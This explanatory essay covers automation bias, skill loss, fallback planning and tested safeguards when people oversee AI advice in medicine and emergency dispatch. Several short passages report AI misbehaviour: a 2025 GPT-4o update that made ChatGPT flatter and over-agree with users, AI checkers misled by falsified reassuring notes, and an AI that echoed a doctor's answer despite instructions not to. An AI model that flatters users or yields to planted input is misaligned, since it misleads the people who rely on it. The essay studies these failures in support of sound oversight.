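It seems sensible to look for a checker that makes different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. It also shows that when errors aren't independent, a more varied set can do better even if its average accuracy is lower. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models shared few errors with the weaker, freely downloadable ones. On one dataset, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07.

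But the weak models were wrong about 34% of the time on that dataset, compared with about 11% for the strong ones. A rough calculation from these averages shows how well each kind would check a strong model.

| Checker | Share of the first model's errors it also gets wrong | Cases where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A strong model from another company | 48% | 11% |
| A weaker downloadable model | 43% | 35% |

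The weaker model would catch slightly more errors, but a person would have to settle three times as many disagreements. When models voted on answers, the three strong models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time on that dataset, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11. On a second dataset, about the safety of AI answers, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% right compared with 68.0%.

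Even the strong checker would catch only about half of the first model's errors, and someone would have to review one case in nine. That could be worthwhile for a drug-dosing tool if a pharmacist is available to look at the disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that work this way. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for some of its wing surfaces and disconnected the system if they disagreed, while a Swedish railway turned its signals red. Both had a safe fallback. A dispatch centre has to choose its own fallback in advance, and agreement between the two programs is still only weak evidence that they are right.

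A second AI helps even less if it sees the first one's conclusion. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* by having models look for security flaws in computer code with notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. When a note falsely claimed that the code contained a necessary safety check, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. When a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

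So these AI checkers accepted reassurance more readily than alarms, which means a high s in the formula. Telling them to be more sceptical didn't reliably help. Having a model verify each claim separately, then showing it the claims that had failed, recovered 12 percentage points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not significant. Code is easier to check than a patient's history, since everything the model needs may be on the page. Until someone runs a similar test on medical or emergency advice, the cautious choice is to give the second AI the original case without the first one's answer.

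For a related reason, the accuracy figure a vendor gives buyers may be too high if another AI graded the answers. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### The competence shadow

In hazard analysis, a miss is a danger that nobody writes down. Siddique argues that an AI draft can increase misses even if every line is correct, because it narrows what the engineer thinks about. He calls this the competence shadow and describes four mechanisms that each reduce the engineer's ability to find hazards the AI left out, with effects that multiply together.

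| Mechanism | What happens | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The engineer thinks in the draft's categories | 0.8 |
| Attention | Most of the time goes on checking what is in the draft | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer drops some findings because the AI didn't have them | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took minutes | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, these leave about 0.10, or a tenth of the engineer's normal ability. Let A be the share of hazards that the AI finds, P the share that a person finds alone with enough time, m the product of the four factors and k the number of reviewers. The main formula is then

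share found = A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − mP)ᵏ]

Siddique sets P at 85% and A at 65%. With one reviewer the result is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The AI finds 65% of the dangers and the engineer adds only three percentage points, although she would have found 85% by herself without the AI's draft. This is a special case of the miss-rate formula in which the AI misses 35% of dangers (a = 35%), the engineer working alone misses 15% (h = 15%), and she accepts every correct AI entry (f = 1). When the AI omits a danger, she accepts the omission 90% of the time (s = 0.90).

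He compares this workflow with three others.

| Workflow | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI writes a draft, then a person reviews it | 68% |
| Person does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three people and an AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
| Person works first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These figures are calculated from assumed values, as Siddique says himself, so they don't settle how engineers should use AI. He chose values that seemed plausible given earlier research on automation bias, and nobody has measured them in safety engineers at work.

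### Testing the model

One printed result is wrong on the model's own terms. Siddique gives 0.74 as the AI capability at which reviewing a draft becomes as good as working alone. His formula for this break-even point, with his values, gives

P(1 − m) ÷ (1 − mP) = 0.85 × 0.899 ÷ 0.914 ≈ 0.84

This makes more sense, because a reviewer who adds almost nothing needs an AI nearly as good as she is. A company whose AI finds 78% of hazards would pass the printed test, but by the formula its reviewed drafts would include only about 80% of them, five percentage points fewer than the engineer would find alone.

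The result for separate work is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because that workflow uses three engineers. By the model's formula, the three would find 87.8% of dangers without the AI and 87.9% with it, a gain of about 0.15 percentage points. The 88% also isn't quite comparable with the single engineer's 85%, because the formula for separate work subtracts 12 points for blind spots that everyone shares, and the 85% has no such deduction. If the same formula is applied to one engineer, she finds about 78% alone and 84% with an AI working separately, so on these assumptions the AI helps a lone engineer much more than it helps a team of three.

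Time makes an even bigger difference. Siddique cuts the reviewer's time to 60%, which in his model also cuts her ability to 60%. He says a person who works first faces time pressure too, but his formula for that workflow leaves it out. In the table below, everyone has the same amount of time.

| | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 85% | 51% |
| AI draft, then review | 70% | 68% |
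| Person first, then AI | 90% | 67% |

With enough time, the engineer should clearly work before consulting the AI. When time is short, the two ways of using the AI work about equally well, and either is much better than a rushed engineer working without it. So the model supports AI drafts for a company that really can't give its engineers more hours. Siddique would object, fairly, that managers often cut the hours because of the draft.

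The assumption that ability shrinks in proportion to time is probably too harsh. Engineers tend to find the obvious hazards early, so someone with 30% of the usual time for exploring should find more than 30% of what she normally would. Correcting this would make reviewing an AI draft look better, but other assumptions already make it look too good. The model counts only the real hazards that end up on the list, so it leaves out the burden of sorting out nonsense, although most of the scenarios in the HAZOP test made no sense. It also assumes that the hazards the AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the rest.

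The model can't show any harm from working first, because its formula for that order starts with the engineer's full 85% and only adds to it. But an engineer may make a less careful first pass if she knows an AI will look for gaps afterwards. If she found 80% instead of 85%, the AI's additions would bring the total to about 86%, and most of the advantage of working first would be gone. Trials that compare working orders are better evidence on this than any choice of parameters.

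Still, Siddique's main argument doesn't depend on his exact values. An engineer who finds 85% of hazards alone does better reviewing a draft from an AI that finds 65% only if she keeps more than two thirds of her normal ability to find what the AI missed. The mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study kept about 55%. At that level, she and the AI would together find 81% of the hazards, much better than 68% but still below the 85% she finds alone.

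A company could measure fairly cheaply how well engineers notice hazards missing from an AI draft. It could choose a past project whose hazards are well known, remove a few of them from an AI draft, and give the draft to half of a group of engineers while the other half start from a blank page. Dividing the share of removed hazards that the first half find by the share that the second half find would give the number that Siddique had to assume.

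## What happens when the AI fails and people must take over

The calculations so far assume that the AI is running and that the people working with it are as good at the job as they were before it was introduced. Both assumptions become less likely to hold over time. The software may crash or become less accurate, and the people who then have to take over may not have done the work unaided for years.

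### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of automated industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore spend most of their time watching, but must take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that they need more skill than average at that moment, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintains it.

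An operator who is out of practice tends to overshoot when she adjusts a process, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own correction. She also finds it harder to recall knowledge she rarely uses, and she may not know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to work it out while things get worse.

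The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The pilots had little training in flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled an aircraft that was still controllable, and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

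AI advice takes away less practice than an autopilot does, because a doctor who uses it still examines the patient and makes the decision. But she may no longer practise looking for signs of danger.

### How a fallback decays

A fallback is the people, skills and procedures that take over when the AI is unavailable or distrusted. It can decay without anyone deciding to give it up. Experienced staff get slower at working without the AI, managers leave posts empty because fewer calls come in, and nobody updates the paper forms. New staff may never learn the task at all. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", a term from Berzin and Topol, to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had.

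When an AI fails, a shortage of staff can matter more than a loss of skill. Suppose a dispatch centre receives 100 calls an hour and has ten call-takers who can each handle ten. An AI assistant takes over 30 of the calls, and the centre leaves three posts empty as people retire. The seven remaining call-takers can handle the other 70 calls, so the centre seems fully staffed on a normal day. If the assistant then fails, they can still answer only 70 calls an hour, and the queue grows by 30 every hour. If they are also out of practice and manage only eight calls each, it grows by 44.

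Lake County, Indiana, was already short of call-takers when it bought the voice assistant AVA. If the assistant stops working, the county may have nobody to take the calls AVA was handling.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can remove the ones she finds. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

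Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the tool was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool.

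| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI.

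The last row of the table makes this explanation less certain. If the doctors had lost only their skill at working unaided, and the AI helped them as much as its makers hope, detection with AI should have risen above 28.4%. Instead it was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Something else may have reduced detection on all days.

A heavier workload is one possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly, but Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the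 researchers had no record of how long the inspections took.

Detection also fell very unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though this difference could be due to chance. It tended to fall furthest at the centres that had found the most adenomas at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

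*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with doctors finding as many advanced adenomas as before. But advanced adenomas were so rare in the study that the result is compatible with the number found per patient falling by almost half.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to waiting for a box on the screen may look less carefully when there is no box. This is just as bad for the patient, but a habit may be quicker to correct than a lost skill is to regain.

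### Evidence that skills can last

A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

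| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. By a rough calculation, though, the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

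Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harmful effect may have worn off in their case. This is only partly reassuring about outages, because when a tool fails suddenly, the doctors who must work without it were relying on it the day before.

The Polish study also raises a problem for a popular remedy, regular practice with the AI switched off, which Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend in a letter about the study. The Polish doctors already did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the AI, so either something else caused much of the fall in their performance, or ordinary work without AI isn't enough to maintain their skills. Practice might help more if doctors learned what they had missed.

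Long-term use of AI doesn't necessarily erode doctors' skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons.

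The evidence on beginners is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help were worse at understanding and debugging code, especially if they used the help passively. The results may differ because the endoscopy AI draws a box around what a trainee overlooked, while an AI that supplies finished code lets her avoid thinking through the problem.

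Aviation has better evidence that practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land only a few times a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If the same holds in medicine, a doctor may become worse at noticing what the camera shows while still handling it well.

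### Four ways an AI tool can fail

| Failure | What staff see |
|---|---|
| Complete outage | No advice, or an error message |
| Gradual loss of accuracy | Normal-looking advice that is wrong more often |
| Supplier's update | Advice that may differ for the same case |
| Bad input | Sensible advice about the wrong facts |

When an AI system goes down completely, other systems often fail at the same time. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure didn't involve AI advice. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Alaska's state troopers reported that 911 centres across the state weren't working properly, and Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments.

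*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to look for disruption at 2,232 US hospitals and detected it at 759. The scans couldn't prove that CrowdStrike caused every disruption, or show whether any patients were harmed. An AI tool on the affected computers would have gone down with the patient records, so a fallback that depends on those records would have failed too.

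A model can become less accurate without any fault in the software when patients, equipment or working habits change. The University of Pennsylvania's health system used a model to identify cancer patients at high risk of dying, so that doctors would discuss their wishes with them in time. Parikh and colleagues found in *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (2022) that the model flagged far fewer patients as high-risk once the pandemic began. Patients were having fewer laboratory tests, which probably left the model with less information about how ill they were.

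The share of dying patients that the model identified fell by about 7 percentage points. Parikh later told KFF Health News that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Doctors had little chance of noticing, because they see no prompt both when a patient is well and when the model misses a dying one. The usual measures of overall accuracy had also barely changed.

A supplier's update can change a tool's behaviour overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that its formal tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Millions of users could see that change, but a hospital might not notice if an update made a model slightly worse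 at recognising one rare disease.

Even a model that works perfectly can give wrong results if its input is wrong. If a laboratory mixes up two patients' blood samples, the model will give each patient the other's risk score. Software can reject an impossible reading, such as a body temperature of 70°C, but not a plausible one from the wrong person.

### Why silent failure is worse

Bainbridge argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She observed that a control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. AI advice can get worse unnoticed even without such compensation, because people still see the same kind of score or sentence and have no reason to take over.

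Take call-takers who follow all of a tool's alerts and accept its silence 80% of the time. After years with the tool, they would miss 20% of dangerous calls by themselves. The miss-rate formula from the previous section then gives these results:

| | Missed by the tool | Missed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tool works normally | 10% | 8% |
| Tool is down | – | 20% |
| Tool has declined unnoticed | 50% | 42% |

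A silent failure can also last much longer than an outage. If the centre receives 100 dangerous calls a month, a two-day outage causes less than one extra miss on average, provided enough people are available to answer the phones. Three months of unnoticed decline cause about 100 extra misses. These invented figures describe a severe decline, but a milder one can also cancel the tool's benefit. If the tool missed 25% of dangerous calls, the centre would end up missing 21%, slightly more than with no tool.

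### When a skill can safely lapse

Some skills are probably not worth keeping. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth quotes Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI, as saying that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart the way their predecessors did before the stethoscope. The surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that he worried colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Surgeons later learned to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

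The arithmetic often supports this view. Let u be the share of procedures in which the AI is working, g the gain in detection when it works, and l the loss when it doesn't, both compared with the time before AI. Patients are better off overall if u × g is greater than (1 − u) × l, which means

u > l ÷ (g + l)

Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. If doctors who are used to AI lose 6 points when it is off, as in Poland, the AI has to work in only 43% of procedures to break even. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the gain, because some doctors in the comparison groups may have become worse through using AI. If this explains 6 of the 8 points, the AI has to work in 75% of procedures, which a hospital would expect of any tool it keeps. On the raw Polish figures,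 even an AI that never failed would not break even, because doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had before it was introduced. Whether the AI improves detection therefore matters much more here than how often it fails.

The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, also quoted by Rosenbluth, explains that people have to keep supervising AI, unlike a stethoscope, because algorithms can behave differently as the world around them changes. In colonoscopy, nobody learns about most missed adenomas at the time, so comparing the AI with skilled doctors who work without it is one of the few ways to detect a decline in its performance. A hospital could keep a small group of such doctors even if it let the rest lose the skill.

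Before letting a skill lapse, an organisation should know how often the tool works properly. A tool with 99% uptime is still unavailable for more than three and a half days a year, and the figure usually doesn't account for hours when the tool runs but gives bad advice. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, which would also show how much worse performance is likely to be when the tool is down.

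Staff also need to rehearse the fallback, including how to work without patient records and phones. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. Practising on real patients can harm them if the AI helps. If it raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, a doctor who examines ten patients without it will, on average, miss an adenoma in about one of them that she would have found with it. A simulator avoids this and can include rare emergencies, though it can't include faults that nobody has thought of.

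The rehearsal should use the number of people who would actually be on duty. The imaginary dispatch centre with seven call-takers would discover within an hour that it can't cope with 100 calls. It could then arrange for a neighbouring centre to take some of them, provided the neighbour doesn't depend on the same AI supplier.

Some services can wait until the AI is repaired. A hospital can usually postpone routine colonoscopies for two days, so it needs few doctors who can do them as well without AI. Emergency calls need an immediate answer, so a dispatch centre shouldn't let AI take over answering them unless it has another way to do it.

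## Which safeguards work and what the law requires

A fallback limits the damage once people know the AI has failed. More often, the tool is running but gives a wrong answer that looks like its other answers, so organisations also need safeguards that help people notice the error before they act on it. Researchers have tested a few of these safeguards in good trials. Others are standard advice, but hardly anyone has checked whether they reduce harm.

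### Making people think before they see the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis, that interrupts a quick judgement and makes someone reason. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 people recruited online photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, and it picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

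Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes the AI's confidence level. Under the forcing designs, participants either had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
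|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Forcing barely changed accuracy over all meals, which suggests that it made participants slightly less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the table puts their accuracy on those meals at 67%, compared with 72% when the advice appeared at once. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower average accuracy unless the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. A hospital might still accept lower average accuracy if the errors that forcing prevents are the deadly ones.

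Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose between two screens by surveying its staff could easily pick the riskier one. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were lay people paid $2.50 to answer questions about dinner, and the effect may be quite different in size for nurses.

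### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

A trial with doctors gave a less clear answer about whether the doctor or the AI should go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group the AI analysed each case first. In the other the doctor answered first, pasted the answer into the system and then saw the AI's analysis. The system also summarised where the two agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

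Doctors scored 82% on average when they went first and 85% when the AI did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 9 points higher (plausible range 1 to 16). They were also about a minute faster per case, though this could be chance.

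This seems to contradict the competence shadow model, in which an engineer finds far more hazards by working before the AI does. But GPT-4 alone scored 87% to 90% on these cases, depending on the measure, compared with 75% for doctors who used only ordinary reference sources, so following it usually helped. The researchers also planted no errors. A doctor who starts from the AI's analysis will probably do better on average when the AI is better at diagnosis, but worse in the cases where it is badly wrong. No trial has measured both effects in the same doctors.

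When doctors record their own answers before seeing the AI's advice, a hospital can tell which decisions the AI improved and which it made worse. Average scores and final answers alone don't show this. Everett and colleagues compared doctors' answers before and after the advice and found that the AI improved decisions about diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The 75% baseline came from the same first answers, so some of the improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

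The trial also revealed a fault in the design. When the AI could read the doctor's answer, it no longer provided an independent check. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer. Software can easily prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its analysis.

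Another reason for trainees to work first is that they need the practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* recommends supervision in which trainees state their own reasoning before they see the AI's, though this is a proposal rather than a tested result.

### Explanations and confidence displays

In the meal experiment, hardly any participants caught the AI's errors, even though its explanation gave them something to check. The screen listed every ingredient that the AI had recognised. Each error came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so participants could have caught it by noticing that an obvious item on the plate was missing from the list.

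Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 US clinicians and found that advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy fell by 9 points, not a significant improvement.

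*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* offers a more hopeful account, in which people decide, more or less sensibly, whether checking is worth the effort. In its experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. Buyers can therefore judge an explanation by how much easier it makes checking. A call-taker can judge a cardiac arrest alert in two seconds if it quotes the caller's words "he's sort of snoring", but if it comes with a paragraph about risk factors, she has to do most of the work herself and probably won't.

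Showing the AI's confidence has a similar record. In the meal experiment, adding it to the explanation made no significant difference. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which AI advice didn't improve accuracy on average because the radiologists gave it too little weight. The advice helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases it is confident about, and that radiologists read the rest and see its advice only when they are in doubt. This would work well with a calibrated model but would be dangerous with one like GPT-5.6 Sol, which was highly confident in nearly all of its wrong answers in the audit described earlier.

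Advice can also state what it depends on. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that lists several treatments, the facts that would rule each one in or out, and what to do if the preferred option proves impossible. The researchers had 250 doctors write treatment plans and scored the plans out of 100 against requirements set by a panel of specialists. Plans averaged 53 without help, 61 with a search tool and 66 with the conditional advice. Both tools used the same medical knowledge, so the 5-point difference between them probably came from how the conditional tool organised it. But the score measures the quality of written plans, not patient outcomes, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

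### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that an AI can improve a working safety process comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the second reader's time went to the women most likely to have cancer.

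Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then compared the cancers found between screenings, including those the readers had missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
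|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. This result met the trial's own standard for showing that the new process was not meaningfully worse.

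AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That reasoning is fair, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

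The researchers also checked for harm before the trial was complete. According to Sánchez, their analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined. Seattle's fire department kept expanding its use of AI without a comparable check.

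Another screening programme can't assume the same results after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. This update was an improvement, but a programme can only tell whether the next one is by retesting.

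The AI can also work as a separate reader. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than two radiologists alone. Radiologists who read without seeing the AI's result can't be misled when it flags nothing, but this arrangement doesn't save reading time as MASAI's did.

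### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Language models have been tested less with real patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 75% of simulated consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without it. The largest test in working clinics had less encouraging results.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 103 officers an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant, which officers could ignore, read their notes as they typed and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one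 and red for a critical one.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back still ill, needed more urgent care or suffered harm. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. But the two groups came from a different mix of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI may have had an effect anywhere from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

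Independent experts judged that officers with the AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. But better notes can still contain invented facts. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials of clinicians working with language models and found that documentation improved while factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%.

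The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan trial. They rated 918 pieces of advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and rejected it in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Subtracting all 82 cases with doubtful advice and all 195 with full compliance leaves at least 439 in which an officer departed from sound advice without a good reason. At most 42 of the unjustified responses can be due to over-reliance on unsafe advice. In these clinics, a safeguard that made officers more sceptical would probably have done harm.

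Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the AI among 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560. They note that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) also describes the effects of such tools on patients as uncertain. The assistant cost about four cents per patient, so it doesn't need a large benefit to be worth using.

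### Testing the tool and the people who check it

Most organisations will never run a trial of this size, but they can take several cheaper measures. The amount of evidence for these measures varies widely.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Running the tool silently on local cases | Has exposed serious faults; no trial of its effect on harm |
| Planting known errors | Related experiments in visual search; little on AI advice |
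| Logging and reviewing overrides | Useful in research; otherwise only recommended |
| Reporting incidents | Long used in aviation; for AI advice, only recommended |
| Naming someone who can switch the tool off | Only recommended |

The University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model on past patients, which gave much the same evidence as a silent run, where staff don't see the tool's output. A hospital can find a bad tool without an enormous sample. Measuring a miss rate of around 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 dangerous cases, or roughly 2,000 hospital stays if 7% of patients develop sepsis, as in Michigan. A silent run can't show how staff will respond, so *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues for also testing doctors and AI together.

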